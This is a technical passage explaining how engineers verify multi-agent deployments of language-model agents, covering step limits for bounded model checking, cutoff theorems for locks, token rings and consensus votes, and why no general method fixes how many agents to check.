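On some models, the answer to the second question is never no, however large k becomes, because the solver can loop through safe states that the real system never reaches and then step to a violation. Biere and colleagues describe a remedy that requires all the states in the query to differ. Induction then succeeds at some k on any finite model that satisfies the property. But the solver has to compare every pair of states, so ten times as many steps require about a hundred times as many comparisons. The k it needs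 may also again be enormous.

### Violations that need a loop

A counterexample to a liveness property such as "B eventually deploys" has to contain a loop. To look for one, the solver's formula keeps the starting state and the k steps, requires that B is not deploying in any of the states, and adds

T(sₖ,s₀) ∨ T(sₖ,s₁) ∨ … ∨ T(sₖ,sₖ)

so that the last state can lead back to one already visited. Researchers call the resulting path a lasso: a stretch of rope, possibly of no length, followed by a loop. In the repaired lock, k = 2 is enough to find the run in which A keeps taking the lock while B waits, because A's third step returns the system to its starting state.

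Liveness properties usually need a higher step limit than safety properties. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) gives the diameter as a sufficient limit for simple safety properties and the recurrence diameter for simple liveness properties. For the two-agent lock, the diameter is 4 and the recurrence diameter is 7. Liveness needs the larger limit because a lasso may have to follow a longer path to avoid the good event, while a safety violation needs only the shortest path to a bad state.

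The solver can also search for a run of k steps in which B never deploys. If none exists, B always deploys within k steps. An engineer can try both this query and the lasso query at increasing values of k. On a finite model, one of the two will eventually show whether B always deploys.

### What pushes errors deeper in agent systems

Counters are the simplest cause of deep errors. Suppose an agent's access token is valid for fifty deployments, and the lock stops working properly when the token expires. Each job in the lock model takes three steps, so the first deployment with an expired token starts at step 151. A search of twenty steps covers fewer than seven of that agent's jobs. Retries have the same effect. If an agent gives up after five failures, the search must include all five to check what the agent does next. The deadlock in the survey-paper protocol took 97 steps to reach and required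 a reviewer to send work back after another agent had left.

A delayed trigger causes behavior that a check of too few steps misses. If agents may delete a lock file once it is an hour old, and the model's clock advances one minute per step, then no agent deletes the file in the first sixty steps. Budgets that run down also delay behavior. For example, a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run fills the window, the software around the model may summarise or drop older messages, perhaps including the instruction to take the lock, and the agent then behaves differently.

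Growing memory raises the completeness threshold. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* gives the obvious upper limit on the threshold as exponential in the number of bits that describe a state. A hundred yes-or-no facts in an agent's notes allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. If the notes can grow forever, the model has infinitely many states and may have no completeness threshold. If the model records the whole history, it also has no lassos, because a system that always adds to its log never returns to an earlier state.

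As with the retry counter, engineers can often make these errors appear within a few steps by making the model more permissive, though this also causes some false alarms. They can let the token expire at any time, or replace the clock with a free choice of whether to treat the lock as stale.

Raising k until the solver can no longer finish is a weaker remedy. Biere and colleagues found, from experience up to 2003, that solvers usually could not reach errors beyond about 80 steps in a reasonable time. One exception was a 144-step case in the memory system of an Alpha processor, which engineers at the computer maker Compaq handled in about three hours. Solvers have improved since, and some deep errors are within reach. For example, the shortest route to an error that Amazon's engineers found in their database DynamoDB had 35 steps.

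### How long agents actually run

Twenty steps is short for a current agent run. *Interlock* (2026) recorded 32,370 runs that ended normally. The median run had 40 tool calls, and one run in twenty had about 70 or more. The median run also contained about 74,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a 64,000-token context window can hold. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found median run lengths of 39 to 42 turns for the language model Nemotron-3 30B and 70 to 74 turns for the larger Nemotron-3 550B, and one turn can include several tool calls. In one of the longest runs in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user keeps asking for changes, the agent took over 1,000 steps.

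Tasks in other benchmarks take far fewer steps. The three benchmarks in *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) average about 3, 6 and 14 tool calls per task. A team that based its step limit on one of these would badly underestimate how many steps a coding agent takes.

Figures from everyday use are close to those for coding benchmarks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Each user message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four such exchanges, which implies roughly 40 actions per session. The analysis excluded use without a person in the loop, which is probably the closest match to a deployment of 2,000 agents.

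The longest runs have been getting longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of all stretches of uninterrupted work lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The best-known measure of long tasks is the time horizon estimated by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI model completes half the time. It can't be converted into a number of steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. The estimates are also imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked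 METR's analysis and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. These findings give a team good reason to expect longer runs next year, but they don't provide a value for k.

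Before comparing any of these counts with a step limit, a team has to find out how many of the actions appear in the model. An agent that makes 40 tool calls to prepare one release takes only three steps in the lock model, but 40 in a model that includes every tool call.

The steps of all the agents also count towards the same limit. If two agents make 40 modelled calls each, the run has 80 steps, and a 20-step search covers a quarter of it. With 2,000 agents, the run has 80,000 steps, and at most 20 agents act in the first 20 steps. These figures assume that each agent does only one job. Locks, files and notes usually stay in place when a job ends, so an error can build up over many jobs, and 2,000 agents each doing 50 such jobs make four million calls in a day.

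A team can enforce a step limit by design. If software stops every run after ten modelled actions per agent and restores all shared files before the next run, two agents can take at most twenty steps per run. A twenty-step search then covers everything the modelled pair can do. The safety claim has to include both the cut-off and the reset. A team that wants to keep what its agents have learned between jobs can't use this approach.

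### Proofs for agents that remember

Replacing a language model with a free choice leaves its memory out of the model being checked. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) include memory. Their agents are small recurrent neural networks that pass a list of numbers from each step to the next, and their surroundings may respond in more than one way. The list can take infinitely many values. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide a property with a fixed step limit, but that no algorithm can decide every property without one. No general algorithm can therefore compute a completeness threshold for such agents, because searching up to that threshold would then decide every property.

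Some cases can still be decided. To prove that a property always holds, the method looks for a set of states that contains every starting state, that no step can leave, and in which the property is true. To prove that an event is not guaranteed to happen, it can look for a lasso, which is a run that returns to an earlier state and can repeat forever without the event occurring. Here, both the surroundings and the agent's memory must return to exactly the same values.

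The first approach worked on a standard control problem, keeping a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart from side to side. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units each, Hosseini and colleagues proved that the pole stays within the required angle forever. They proved this for four different angles, and each proof took 5 to 12 seconds and a search depth of only one or two steps. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks did not finish within the 10,000-second limit. Network size alone was therefore a poor guide to difficulty. In a second problem, swinging up a pendulum, the search went as deep as 20 steps, and three of the four checks on the two-layer network reached the time limit. The proofs also apply to a simplified version of the physics, which replaces curves with straight-line pieces.

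All these results without a step limit concern one agent. For several agents, Hosseini and colleagues checked only properties with step limits, from 0 to 9. In their setting, two or four agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding, and each agent's network had two recurrent layers of eight units. The running time grew almost exponentially with the step limit. They checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, or keeps coming back to one, but not whether the agents collide.

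## When a few agents provably stand for any number

A team that has modelled two of its 2,000 agents needs a separate argument for the other 1,998, even if its proof covers runs of any length. For some kinds of design, researchers have already proved that checking a few agents is enough to cover any number, and the repaired lock is one of these designs.

### What a cutoff is

A parameterized system is a family of systems built from the same agent description, one for each number of agents. Researchers call the description a template. If T is the template, T(n) is the system in which n copies of T run together. For the repaired lock, T has the local states waiting, deploying and reporting. T(2) is the pair that the team checked, and T(2000) is the whole modelled deployment. A number c is a cutoff for a property φ if

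T(1), …, T(c) all satisfy φ ⇒ T(n) satisfies φ for every n

Definitions of the cutoff c vary slightly. In *Reactive Synthesis*, Khalimov (2018) requires that, for each larger system, T(c) satisfies φ if and only if that system does. One check at size c is then enough for all larger sizes, and a violation at size c means every larger system has one too. Systems smaller than c need their own checks, which matters if only a few agents run at night.

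*Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) points out that a cutoff exists for any single system and safety property. If no size fails, c = 1 is a cutoff, and otherwise the smallest failing size is one. This doesn't help a team that doesn't know which case it is in. A useful theorem gives a cutoff based on something an engineer can read off the model, such as how many agents the property names or how many local states the template has. No algorithm can compute a cutoff for every system, and some cutoffs are too large to check, so each theorem covers a limited class of systems and properties. According to *A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* (2021), many algorithms for mutual exclusion, which is the lock's task, have cutoffs that reduce the problem to a few small instances.

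### Locks and other conditions on the other agents

*Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2000) studies systems in which an agent's step may have a guard, a condition on the local states of the other agents. A conjunctive guard requires every other agent to be in one of a specified set of local states, and a disjunctive guard requires at least one other agent to be.

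The repaired lock has a conjunctive guard. Its file is empty exactly when no agent is deploying, so "take the lock if the file is empty" means "start deploying if every other agent is waiting or reporting". Emerson and Kahlon's example is almost the same. Its processes are idle, trying to enter a critical section, or inside it, and the theorem reduces checking mutual exclusion to checking two processes.

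Suppose a run with 2,000 agents ends with agents 7 and 31 both deploying. If we remove the other 1,998 agents and all their steps, agents 7 and 31 can still take all of theirs, because the guards only require other agents to stay out of the deploying state, and removing agents cannot make such a guard fail. The result is a run of the two-agent model that ends in the same violation, so an exhaustive check of two agents would have found it.

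For the property "no two agents deploy at once", the team's search therefore covers all 2,000 modelled agents. Twenty steps are enough for two agents, and the theorem extends the result to any number, so the team doesn't have to search the 2,000-agent model to its full depth of 4,000 steps.

Checking other properties of the same lock takes more agents. For properties about one or two agents, Emerson and Kahlon's general cutoff for each kind of agent is its number of local states plus 2. If the property is about only one agent, the number of local states plus 1 is enough. "Every agent that waits eventually deploys" is such a property, and agents using the lock have three local states, so the cutoff is 4.

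Deadlock needs a different argument, because the removed agents may be the ones blocking the rest. Khalimov, Simon Außerlechner and Swen Jacobs proved separate cutoffs for deadlock. In the table, B is the number of local states and k is the number of agents named in the property. Each cutoff is a number of identical agents, which run alongside one process that may have its own program.

| Guards | Property naming k agents | The same, if every agent keeps taking steps | Deadlock |
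|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | B + k + 1 | 2B + k − 1 | 2B − 1 |
| Conjunctive | k + 1 | k + 1 | 2B − 2 |

The deadlock cutoff for conjunctive guards applies only if each guard rules out a single local state. The lock's guard rules out only "deploying", so its deadlock cutoff is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. A two-agent search that finds no errors therefore rules out double deployments among 2,000 agents, but under this theorem it does not rule out deadlock among them. The middle entry for conjunctive guards applies only if every agent that keeps taking steps also keeps returning to its initial state.

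A disjunctive guard suits approvals, for example "deploy once some reviewer has approved". Removing an agent can make such a guard fail, because that agent may have been the one that approved. In Emerson and Kahlon's proof, the small run therefore keeps one agent for each local state that any agent reaches in the large run. That agent goes to the state by the quickest route seen in the large run and stays there, so every guard that held in the large run still holds. This takes up to B agents. The small run also needs the k agents named in the property and one agent that keeps moving so that the run never ends.

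With 20 local states and two named agents, the cutoff is 23, and 23 such agents have about 10³⁰ combinations of local states. For properties that must hold in all runs, Emerson and Kahlon found a method that needs much less computation. It starts with the initial local state and repeatedly adds any state that an agent can enter under a guard satisfied by the states found so far. It then deletes the states that were never added and drops the remaining guards. Checking one or two agents with this simplified template gives the same answer, and simplifying takes time quadratic in the template's size.

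Each result covers systems with only one kind of guard, and a small design change can combine both kinds. Suppose the team adds a rule to clear backlogs. If an agent finds the lock taken and sees another agent waiting too, it overwrites the name in the file and deploys. With two agents the rule never applies, because when one holds the lock, only the other can be waiting. With three, A takes the lock, B sees C waiting and overwrites A's name, and two agents are deploying after two steps. The new rule adds a disjunctive guard to a system with a conjunctive one, so the theorem that justified checking two agents no longer applies.

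### Permission passed round a ring

The agents could pass a permission to deploy, called a token, around a fixed circle instead of using a lock. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved cutoffs for these token rings in 1995, and Namjoshi's *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem* (1998) gives the full proofs. The cutoff depends only on which agents the property relates to each other.

| The property relates | Example | Cutoff |
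|---|---|---|
| each agent to nothing else | An agent that asks for the token eventually gets it | 2 |
| each agent to the next one | No two neighbours use the tool they share at once | 3 |
| every pair of agents | No two agents deploy at once | 4 |
| each agent, the next one and any third | After an agent starts its job, the next agent starts before any third does | 5 |

For a property of two agents, the 4 counts those two agents plus one agent for each of the two stretches of ring between them. A large ring looks the same from every position, so one of the two can be agent 0, and the other is some agent j. The property doesn't mention the agents in the stretches, so all that matters about a nonempty stretch is that the token enters it and later leaves. One agent is enough for that, even if the stretch in the large ring has 500. Whether a stretch is empty does matter, because one of the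 two agents then hands the token straight to the other.

In a large ring, agent j can be right after agent 0, right before it, or separated from it by other agents on both sides. A ring of four contains all three cases, as the pairs (0, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 2), but a ring of three lacks the last. By the same reasoning, a ring of two is enough for a property of one agent, with the second agent standing for all the others.

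Namjoshi makes this exact by matching states of the large ring with states of the small one. Two states match if each named agent is in the same local state in both rings and the token is either with the same named agent or in the corresponding stretch. Namjoshi then proves that for every run from one state, there is a run from the matching state in which the named agents do the same things in the same order.

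The two runs may differ in length, because the token takes longer to cross 500 agents than one. The theorem therefore excludes properties that use the operator "at the next step", which temporal logics normally include. Such a property could depend on how many steps the token takes to come back, and so hold in a ring of four but fail in a ring of five. "No violation within twenty steps" also depends on the number of steps, so the theorem does not extend it to larger rings, and the check of the small ring has to cover runs of any length.

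The theorem also requires that all agents run the same program and that exactly one token moves around the ring in one direction. An agent that holds the token must eventually pass it on. Lin's agents sometimes forgot to release a lock, so they would fail this condition. The token must also carry no data. If it carries even one bit, such as "deploy" or "roll back", no algorithm can decide whether such properties hold for rings of every size.

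The only other requirement is that the program have finitely many choices at each step. It may have infinitely many states, so an agent's long memory does not by itself invalidate the cutoff. But someone still has to check the ring of four, which is much harder when each agent has infinitely many states.

*Parameterized model checking of token-passing systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2014) extended such results to other networks. It cites an earlier theorem for general networks, which requires that processes cannot choose the direction in which they send or receive the token. A language model that decides which agent should deploy next would break this condition.

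### Votes decided by a threshold

Agents may also need to agree on something, for example which build to release. Consensus algorithms let a group of processes do this even if some of them crash or some messages get lost. Marić, Sprenger and Basin (2017), in *Cutoff Bounds for Consensus Algorithms*, proved the first cutoffs for fault-tolerant algorithms of this kind. The number of processes to check is

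2d + 1

where d is the least common denominator of the fractions in the algorithm's rules. A rule that needs messages from more than half of the processes has d = 2 and a cutoff of 5. If the rule says two-thirds, d = 3 and the cutoff is 7. All the algorithms that Marić and colleagues examined, including the widely used Paxos, have a cutoff of 5 or 7.

In the simplest of them, the ⅓-rule algorithm, every process sends its current value to all the others in each round. A process that receives messages from more than two-thirds of the group adopts the most common value, or the smallest of the tied values if there is a tie. If all the values it received were the same, it also decides on that value. Checking the algorithm with seven processes is enough to verify it for any number of processes.

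Even seven processes would be hard to check if they could vote on any of a thousand builds. Marić and colleagues proved that if such an algorithm works when the only values are 0 and 1, it works for any ordered set of values. Their tool translates an algorithm into input for the model checker Spin, which then needs to examine only the small binary case.

The proofs require that all processes run the same program in rounds, pass on only values they have received, and treat a value the same way regardless of who sent it. Processes may crash but must not send false messages. A vote among language-model agents can satisfy these conditions if each agent picks an initial value from a fixed list and ordinary software runs the rounds. If the agents run the rounds themselves, one of them may violate the conditions by proposing a compromise, which is a new value, or by telling two other agents different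 things.

### Agents that know things about each other

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, developed cutoffs for properties that can refer to what agents know. Their agent template has finitely many local states and allows asynchronous actions, which one agent performs alone, and synchronous actions, which happen only when all agents perform them together. An agent's next local state depends only on its current one and its own action, and an agent can always do nothing.

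In this framework, agent i knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state where i's local state is the same as it is now. The properties have the form "for all distinct agents i, j, …, on every run", followed by a statement built from "always", "until", "knows" and basic facts about the named agents. They exclude "at the next step" for the same reason as before. They can negate basic facts but not knowledge, so an engineer cannot use them to state that no agent ever learns another's password.

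The cutoff is the number of different agents named in the property, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that it is the smallest possible. One half of the proof removes the unnamed agents from a large system, much as in the lock example. The other half adds agents to a small system and has each one copy agent 1. Whenever agent 1 acts alone, the added agents repeat the action one after another, so they are ready for a synchronous action whenever agent 1 is.

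Their example has any number of robots, each on its own track and starting at position 0. A robot should stop in the goal region, positions 2 to 4, and never at positions 0 or 1. Its sensor may be off by one in either direction, so the robot stops when the reading is at least 3. That reading means the robot is at position 2 or beyond, and it cannot pass position 4 because the lowest possible reading there is 3. A synchronous action keeps the robots level by preventing any robot from moving to the next position until all those still running have caught up.

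Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked four properties:

- A robot in the goal region never leaves it. (one robot needed; true)
- A robot never stops at position 0 or 1. (one robot; true)
- A robot that has stopped knows that every other robot is in the goal region. (two robots; true)
- A robot that has stopped knows that every other robot has stopped too. (two robots; false, because sensor readings may differ)

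A tool called MCMAS-P implements the method. It counts the agents named in the property, builds a system of that size and passes it to the model checker MCMAS. For the third property, it checked two robots, with 201 states, in under 0.1 seconds. Checking larger groups directly took 18 seconds for 30 robots and 868 seconds for 60, and the tool had not finished building the model for 90 robots after an hour. Thirty robots have about 10²⁷ states, far too many for a checker to list one by one. MCMAS stores sets of states in compressed form, which works well when the agents are this regular. The result of a direct check still applies only to the number of robots checked.

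The copying argument also shows that systems in this class cannot have locks, because no agent can stop another from acting alone. If one agent can reach the deploying state, a second can reach it by copying the first agent's steps, so two agents can always deploy at once.

Later versions add an environment that interacts with one agent at a time and can represent the lock file. Kouvaros describes two conditions under which the cutoff is quick to compute. The environment must never block an agent that is alone in the system, and each interaction must be possible in only one configuration of the environment. The lock appears to meet both. A lone agent always finds the file empty when it wants to deploy, "take" is possible only when the file is empty, and "release" is possible only when it is not.

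Kouvaros lists other extensions that come closer to a real deployment by allowing agents with different roles, variables with infinitely many possible values, and agents that join or leave while the system runs. One procedure calculates the largest share of faulty agents a system can tolerate. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used the tool to verify published algorithms that robots use to gather or forage, for swarms of any size.

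### Two names in a security protocol

A theorem by Comon-Lundh and Cortier (2003) seems to fit the team's two-agent check exactly. *Security properties* proves that, for a broad class of cryptographic protocols, if an attack exists with n agents, one exists with at most b agents, where b is usually 2. To check secrecy, one honest agent and one dishonest agent are enough.

The idea is to reduce an attack that involves many agents to one that involves two, by renaming every honest agent "Alice" and every dishonest one "Mallory". If no step of the protocol depends on two names being different, each step still works after the renaming, and the secret still leaks. Alice may now be running both sides of a conversation, so the model has to allow an agent to talk to itself. The argument can fail for protocols with "else" branches, because an agent may act on two names not matching.

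In this theorem, however, an agent is a name, not a running process. Alice may take part in any number of sessions (runs of the protocol) at once. Merging 2,000 agents into two does not reduce the number of sessions, so the theorem does not justify checking only two processes that each run the protocol once, or stopping after twenty steps.

Checking only a limited number of sessions can miss attacks. In *A small bound on the number of sessions for security protocols*, Cortier, Dallon and Delaune (2022) say that secrecy with unlimited sessions is undecidable even for simple protocols, although known attacks need only a few sessions. They give an algorithm that computes a set of scenarios sufficient to find any attack. In *Verifying Security Properties in Unbounded Multiagent Systems*, Boureanu, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016) treat sessions as the agents in a parameterized system and state conditions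 under which a cutoff covers any number of them.

The number of agents needed also depends on the type of property. Proving that a vote is private means proving that an observer cannot tell two situations apart, such as the same election with two ballots swapped. Cortier, Dallon and Delaune (2016) report in *Bounding the number of agents, for equivalence too* that one honest and one dishonest agent are no longer enough for properties of this kind.

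### A threshold for Alloy models

Alloy users normally rely on the small-scope hypothesis, but for some models a proof can replace it. A system is data-independent in a type if it only reads in, stores, compares for equality and outputs objects of that type. For models written in a language closely related to Alloy, *A Simple Small Model Theorem for Alloy* (Momtahan, 2004) shows how to calculate a threshold for such a type. If a search with that many objects finds no counterexample, a search with more will not find one either.

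For example, if agents only copy job numbers and check whether two are the same, the system is data-independent in job numbers, and the result at the threshold holds for a million jobs. If agents take the lowest number first, they use the order of the numbers, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem does not usually apply to the agents themselves either, because a model of 2,000 agents has to look up each agent's local state, which is more than copying and comparing names.

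### What a deployment must look like

These theorems are about simple programs. Agents built on language models break most of the theorems' conditions, but software around the agents can often restore them.

| Condition | Results that need it | Agents built on language models | What can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many local states | Emerson and Kahlon; Kouvaros and Lomuscio | Notes and message history keep growing | Software records a few states per agent, and the model treats everything else as a free choice |
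| Identical programs, or a few fixed roles | Emerson and Kahlon; Namjoshi; Marić and colleagues | Prompts, tools and language models differ | One template per role that allows whatever any agent in that role may do |
| Fixed communication pattern | Namjoshi; Aminof and colleagues | Agents choose whom to contact and share files | Coordination runs only through declared channels |
| Bare signals, or values passed on unchanged | Namjoshi; Marić and colleagues | Free text can change what the reader does next | Software accepts only messages from a fixed list |
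| Limited use of identities | Comon-Lundh and Cortier; Marić and colleagues | Agents remember who did what and treat colleagues differently | Rules under which swapping two agents changes nothing |

A cautious agent and a hasty one can have different prompts and still share a template that allows both waiting and deploying. This template over-approximates each of them, so a safety result for any number of copies also covers any mixture of the two, but the check raises more false alarms. If planners must never deploy but workers may, a shared template would let planners deploy as well, so the engineer should use two templates. Emerson and Kahlon's theorem then gives a separate cutoff for each role.

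A lock meets the conditions if it is controlled by software that performs "take" and "release" as single actions and blocks any deployment by an agent that doesn't hold the lock. An agent may think for an hour and fill its memory, but the model being checked represents it only as waiting.

The result also covers a work queue if each job is considered separately. An agent either holds a given job or does not, and may claim it only if no other agent holds it. This is the same rule as for the lock, so checking two agents is enough to show that no two agents ever hold the same job, however many there are. Emerson and Kahlon's guards cannot express rules that depend on order or counting, such as "first come, first served" or "at most three messages in the queue".

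Passing a permission between agents in a fixed order fits the ring theorem if software moves the token and the agents cannot attach a message to it. The software also has to take the token from an agent that keeps it too long, and stop that agent's deployment before the next agent's begins. Agents can send each other instructions through a separate channel, but the theorem then covers the coordination only if those instructions cannot change when an agent may deploy or whether it passes the token on.

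## When no small number of agents is enough

Two agents are enough to check the lock because removing an agent never stops the others from doing what they did before. In other designs, a violation happens only when many agents contribute to it. A check with too few agents passes because the violation is impossible at that size.

### Authority that adds up

Suppose each agent starts with permission to spend $1,000, which counts as one unit of authority. When two agents holding equal amounts meet, one may hand everything it has to the other. The unsafe event is one agent holding 1,024 units, which would let it spend about a million dollars alone. An agent's holdings can only double or drop to zero, so it has 12 local states: 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. Czerner, Esparza and Leroux (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the State Complexity of Population Protocols*, use the same doubling to let a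 group find out whether it has at least 2ᵏ members.

A handover moves units but never creates or destroys them, so n agents always hold n units between them. This means no agent can hold 1,024 units when there are only 1,023 agents, but one can when there are 1,024. First, 512 pairs merge their holdings, leaving 512 agents with 2 units each. Those 512 then pair up the same way, leaving 256 agents with 4 units each, and so on, until one agent holds everything after 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 handovers.

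The table gives the results of exhaustive checks at several sizes. An arrangement records only how many agents hold each amount, not which ones.

| Agents | Reachable arrangements | Largest holding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | no violation |
| 10 | 14 | 8 | no violation |
| 100 | 9,828 | 64 | no violation |
| 1,023 | about 2.3 billion | 512 | no violation |
| 1,024 | about 2.3 billion | 1,024 | violation |

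The first four results are correct and cover runs of any length, but the team's 2,000 agents can still violate the property. Even at 1,024 agents, a breadth-first search would reach the violating arrangement last, because each handover leaves one more agent with nothing and only that arrangement has 1,023 such agents.

One reviewer can satisfy an approval condition for any number of agents, but here each doubling uses up another agent's whole holding. For one agent to reach 1,024 units, the run needs two agents with 512 each, which requires four with 256 each, and so on down to 1,024 agents with one unit each.

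The largest holding is an earlier warning sign than the result. It rises from 2 to 8 to 64 as the group grows, and an engineer can find it with most model checkers by testing a series of lower limits. If it keeps rising with the number of agents, passing the check at 100 agents is no reason to expect a pass at 2,000.

### How high the threshold can be

The pooling rule is a small example of a population protocol, in which identical agents with finitely many local states meet in pairs and change state by fixed rules. Researchers introduced these protocols in 2004 to study networks of simple sensors. In a standard problem, sensors on a flock of birds have to detect whether at least k of the birds are sick. Blondin, Esparza and Jaax (2018), in *Large Flocks of Small Birds*, asked how few local states the sensors need. A safety team has the reverse problem of finding how large a group of agents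 with n local states can become before something new can happen.

If all agents start in the same one of n local states, and the bad event is that some agent enters a particular state, then a bound exists on how many agents are needed to check for it. Czerner and colleagues proved that if a group of any size can reach the bad state, a group of 3ⁿ can. When a group occupies several local states and a meeting between two of them produces a new one, three copies of the group are enough to add the new state without losing any old ones. Two copies supply the agents for the meeting, and the third keeps the old states occupied. Each new state therefore needs at most three times as many agents, and there are at most n states to reach.

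This makes 3ⁿ a cutoff, but it is rarely small enough for a team to check. It is 531,441 for the 12 states of the pooling example and about 3.5 billion for 20 states. In general, the cutoff can't be lowered much, because the pooling rule has a threshold of 2ⁿ⁻².

Asking about all sizes at once is much easier. As in Emerson and Kahlon's method for approvals, an engineer can start with the initial local state and keep adding any state that a meeting between states already in the set can produce. In the pooling example, the set starts with 1, then gains 0 and 2, then 4, and contains 1,024 after ten rounds. This takes seconds by hand and shows that some number of agents can violate the property, but not that the number is 1,024. Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020), in *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols is Easy*, point out that the question is in P, meaning a computer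 can answer it in polynomial time, while most questions about a fixed number of agents belong to the harder class PSPACE. But deciding whether a group can put exactly one agent in a given state, instead of at least one, is extremely hard in the worst case.

Adding leaders raises the threshold. A leader is an agent that has its own starting state and is present in every group, as a coordinator or scheduler might be. Blondin and colleagues built protocols with two leaders that let an agent learn for certain that the group has reached a threshold k. These protocols need only on the order of log log k states, so the threshold is doubly exponential in the number of states. They found this surprising because no agent has enough memory to record even the position of one digit in the binary form of k.

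*Leaderless Population Protocols Decide Double-exponential Thresholds* (Czerner, 2022) gives leaderless protocols that have on the order of n states and a threshold of at least 2^(2ⁿ). This refuted a conjecture stated in *Population Protocols* (2021). Many researchers had expected a single exponential to be the limit for protocols without leaders.

The main difficulty is that agents learn only by meeting each other, so they can't tell directly that a local state is empty. Czerner adapted a technique of Lipton's that pairs up states so that the numbers of agents in each pair always add up to a fixed total k. If one state in a pair has k agents, the other must be empty. Two pairs can together count to k², so each level of the construction squares the limit of the level below. Starting from 2, five squarings give 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and each level adds only a fixed number of states.

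This doesn't contradict the limit of 3ⁿ, which concerns a different event. In Czerner's protocols, the whole group eventually settles on "yes", but no agent ever knows that the answer is final. Agents accept provisionally and keep looking for errors, so some may also answer "yes" for a while in a group that is too small. For thresholds of this kind, Czerner and colleagues proved an upper limit of 2^((2n+2)!) for n states without leaders. *State Complexity of Protocols With Leaders* (Leroux, 2021) proves a nearly matching limit for protocols with leaders.

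Crashes can stop agents from reaching a threshold. If 1,535 agents pool their authority and one crashes while holding 512 units, the others have only 1,023 left, one short of a threshold of 1,024. *Monadic Presburger Predicates have Robust Population Protocols* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) proves that a protocol needs exactly k states to detect a threshold of k reliably, whichever surplus agents crash. A threshold of 1,024 would then need 1,024 states instead of 12, and an engineer could hardly miss the threshold. But a safety claim can't rely on crashes, because a run may have none.

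### Why no general method exists

In 1986, Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite systems, whether all its members are safe. This rules out a program that could read any agent template and calculate how many agents to check. Apt recalls their three-page paper in *Two three pages papers* (2012).

The proof builds a family of systems from any computer program. The nth system runs the program for n steps and raises an alarm if it has finished. Each system is finite, so a model checker can check it. If the program stops after a million steps, the first 999,999 systems are safe and the millionth is not. If it never stops, they are all safe. A method that could decide whether every system in such a family is safe could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

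Apt and Kozen's families may contain a different design for each n, whereas a deployment usually runs copies of the same few agents. In 1988, Ichiro Suzuki proved the corresponding result for identical agents that pass a one-bit token around a ring. In his proof, each agent stores one cell of a computer's memory, and the token carries instructions between cells, over several laps if necessary. A ring of n agents can run a program until the program needs more than n cells. If the bad state is "the program has stopped", rings of every size are safe exactly when the program never stops.

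The same obstacle appears in problems not designed around computer programs. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017) studies robots that move around a ring of locations without remembering their earlier moves. No algorithm can decide safety for rings of every size if the robots act at their own pace, but one can if they all move together.

These theorems rule out a method that works for every design. A team may still be able to prove that its own design is safe, as the theorems about locks and rings with a blank token do for those designs. But free text passed between agents can carry far more than one bit, so a team shouldn't assume that its design belongs to an easy class.

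### Cutoffs that exist but don't help

Despite these results, some cutoff always exists for a given system and safety property, as noted earlier. For the pooling rule, the cutoff is 1,024.

The conflict disappears because a cutoff can exist even when there is no way to calculate it. Suppose the agents in a ring run a program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers, and the bad state is finding one. The cutoff is 1 if the conjecture is true, and otherwise it is the number of agents needed to reach the first counterexample. A cutoff exists either way, but calculating it means settling the conjecture. An algorithm that could calculate a cutoff for every ring of this kind could also decide whether any given program stops, by checking rings up to that size.

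Even a calculable cutoff may be larger than the designer would guess. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* gives an example in which one agent's broadcast moves all the others. The first broadcast puts its sender on a loop of three positions and all the other agents on a loop of five. Each later broadcast moves every agent forward one position, except its sender, which leaves the five-position loop for good. An agent can enter the bad state only when the agents on each loop are at its last position.

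Both loops start at their first positions. As with the two maintenance agents on an hourly timer, they are first at their last positions together after 3 × 5 − 1 = 14 broadcasts. The violation therefore needs 16 agents: one on the small loop, 14 to send the broadcasts, and one to enter the bad state. With 15 agents, the fourteenth broadcast removes the last agent from the large loop, leaving none to enter the bad state.

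For the maintenance agents, this arithmetic determined how many steps to search. Here it determines how many agents to check, because each broadcast uses up an agent. If the loops have p and q positions, and p and q share no factor greater than 1, the violation needs pq + 1 agents. With loops of 44 and 45 positions, the violation first appears at 1,981 agents, so a check of 1,980 passes.

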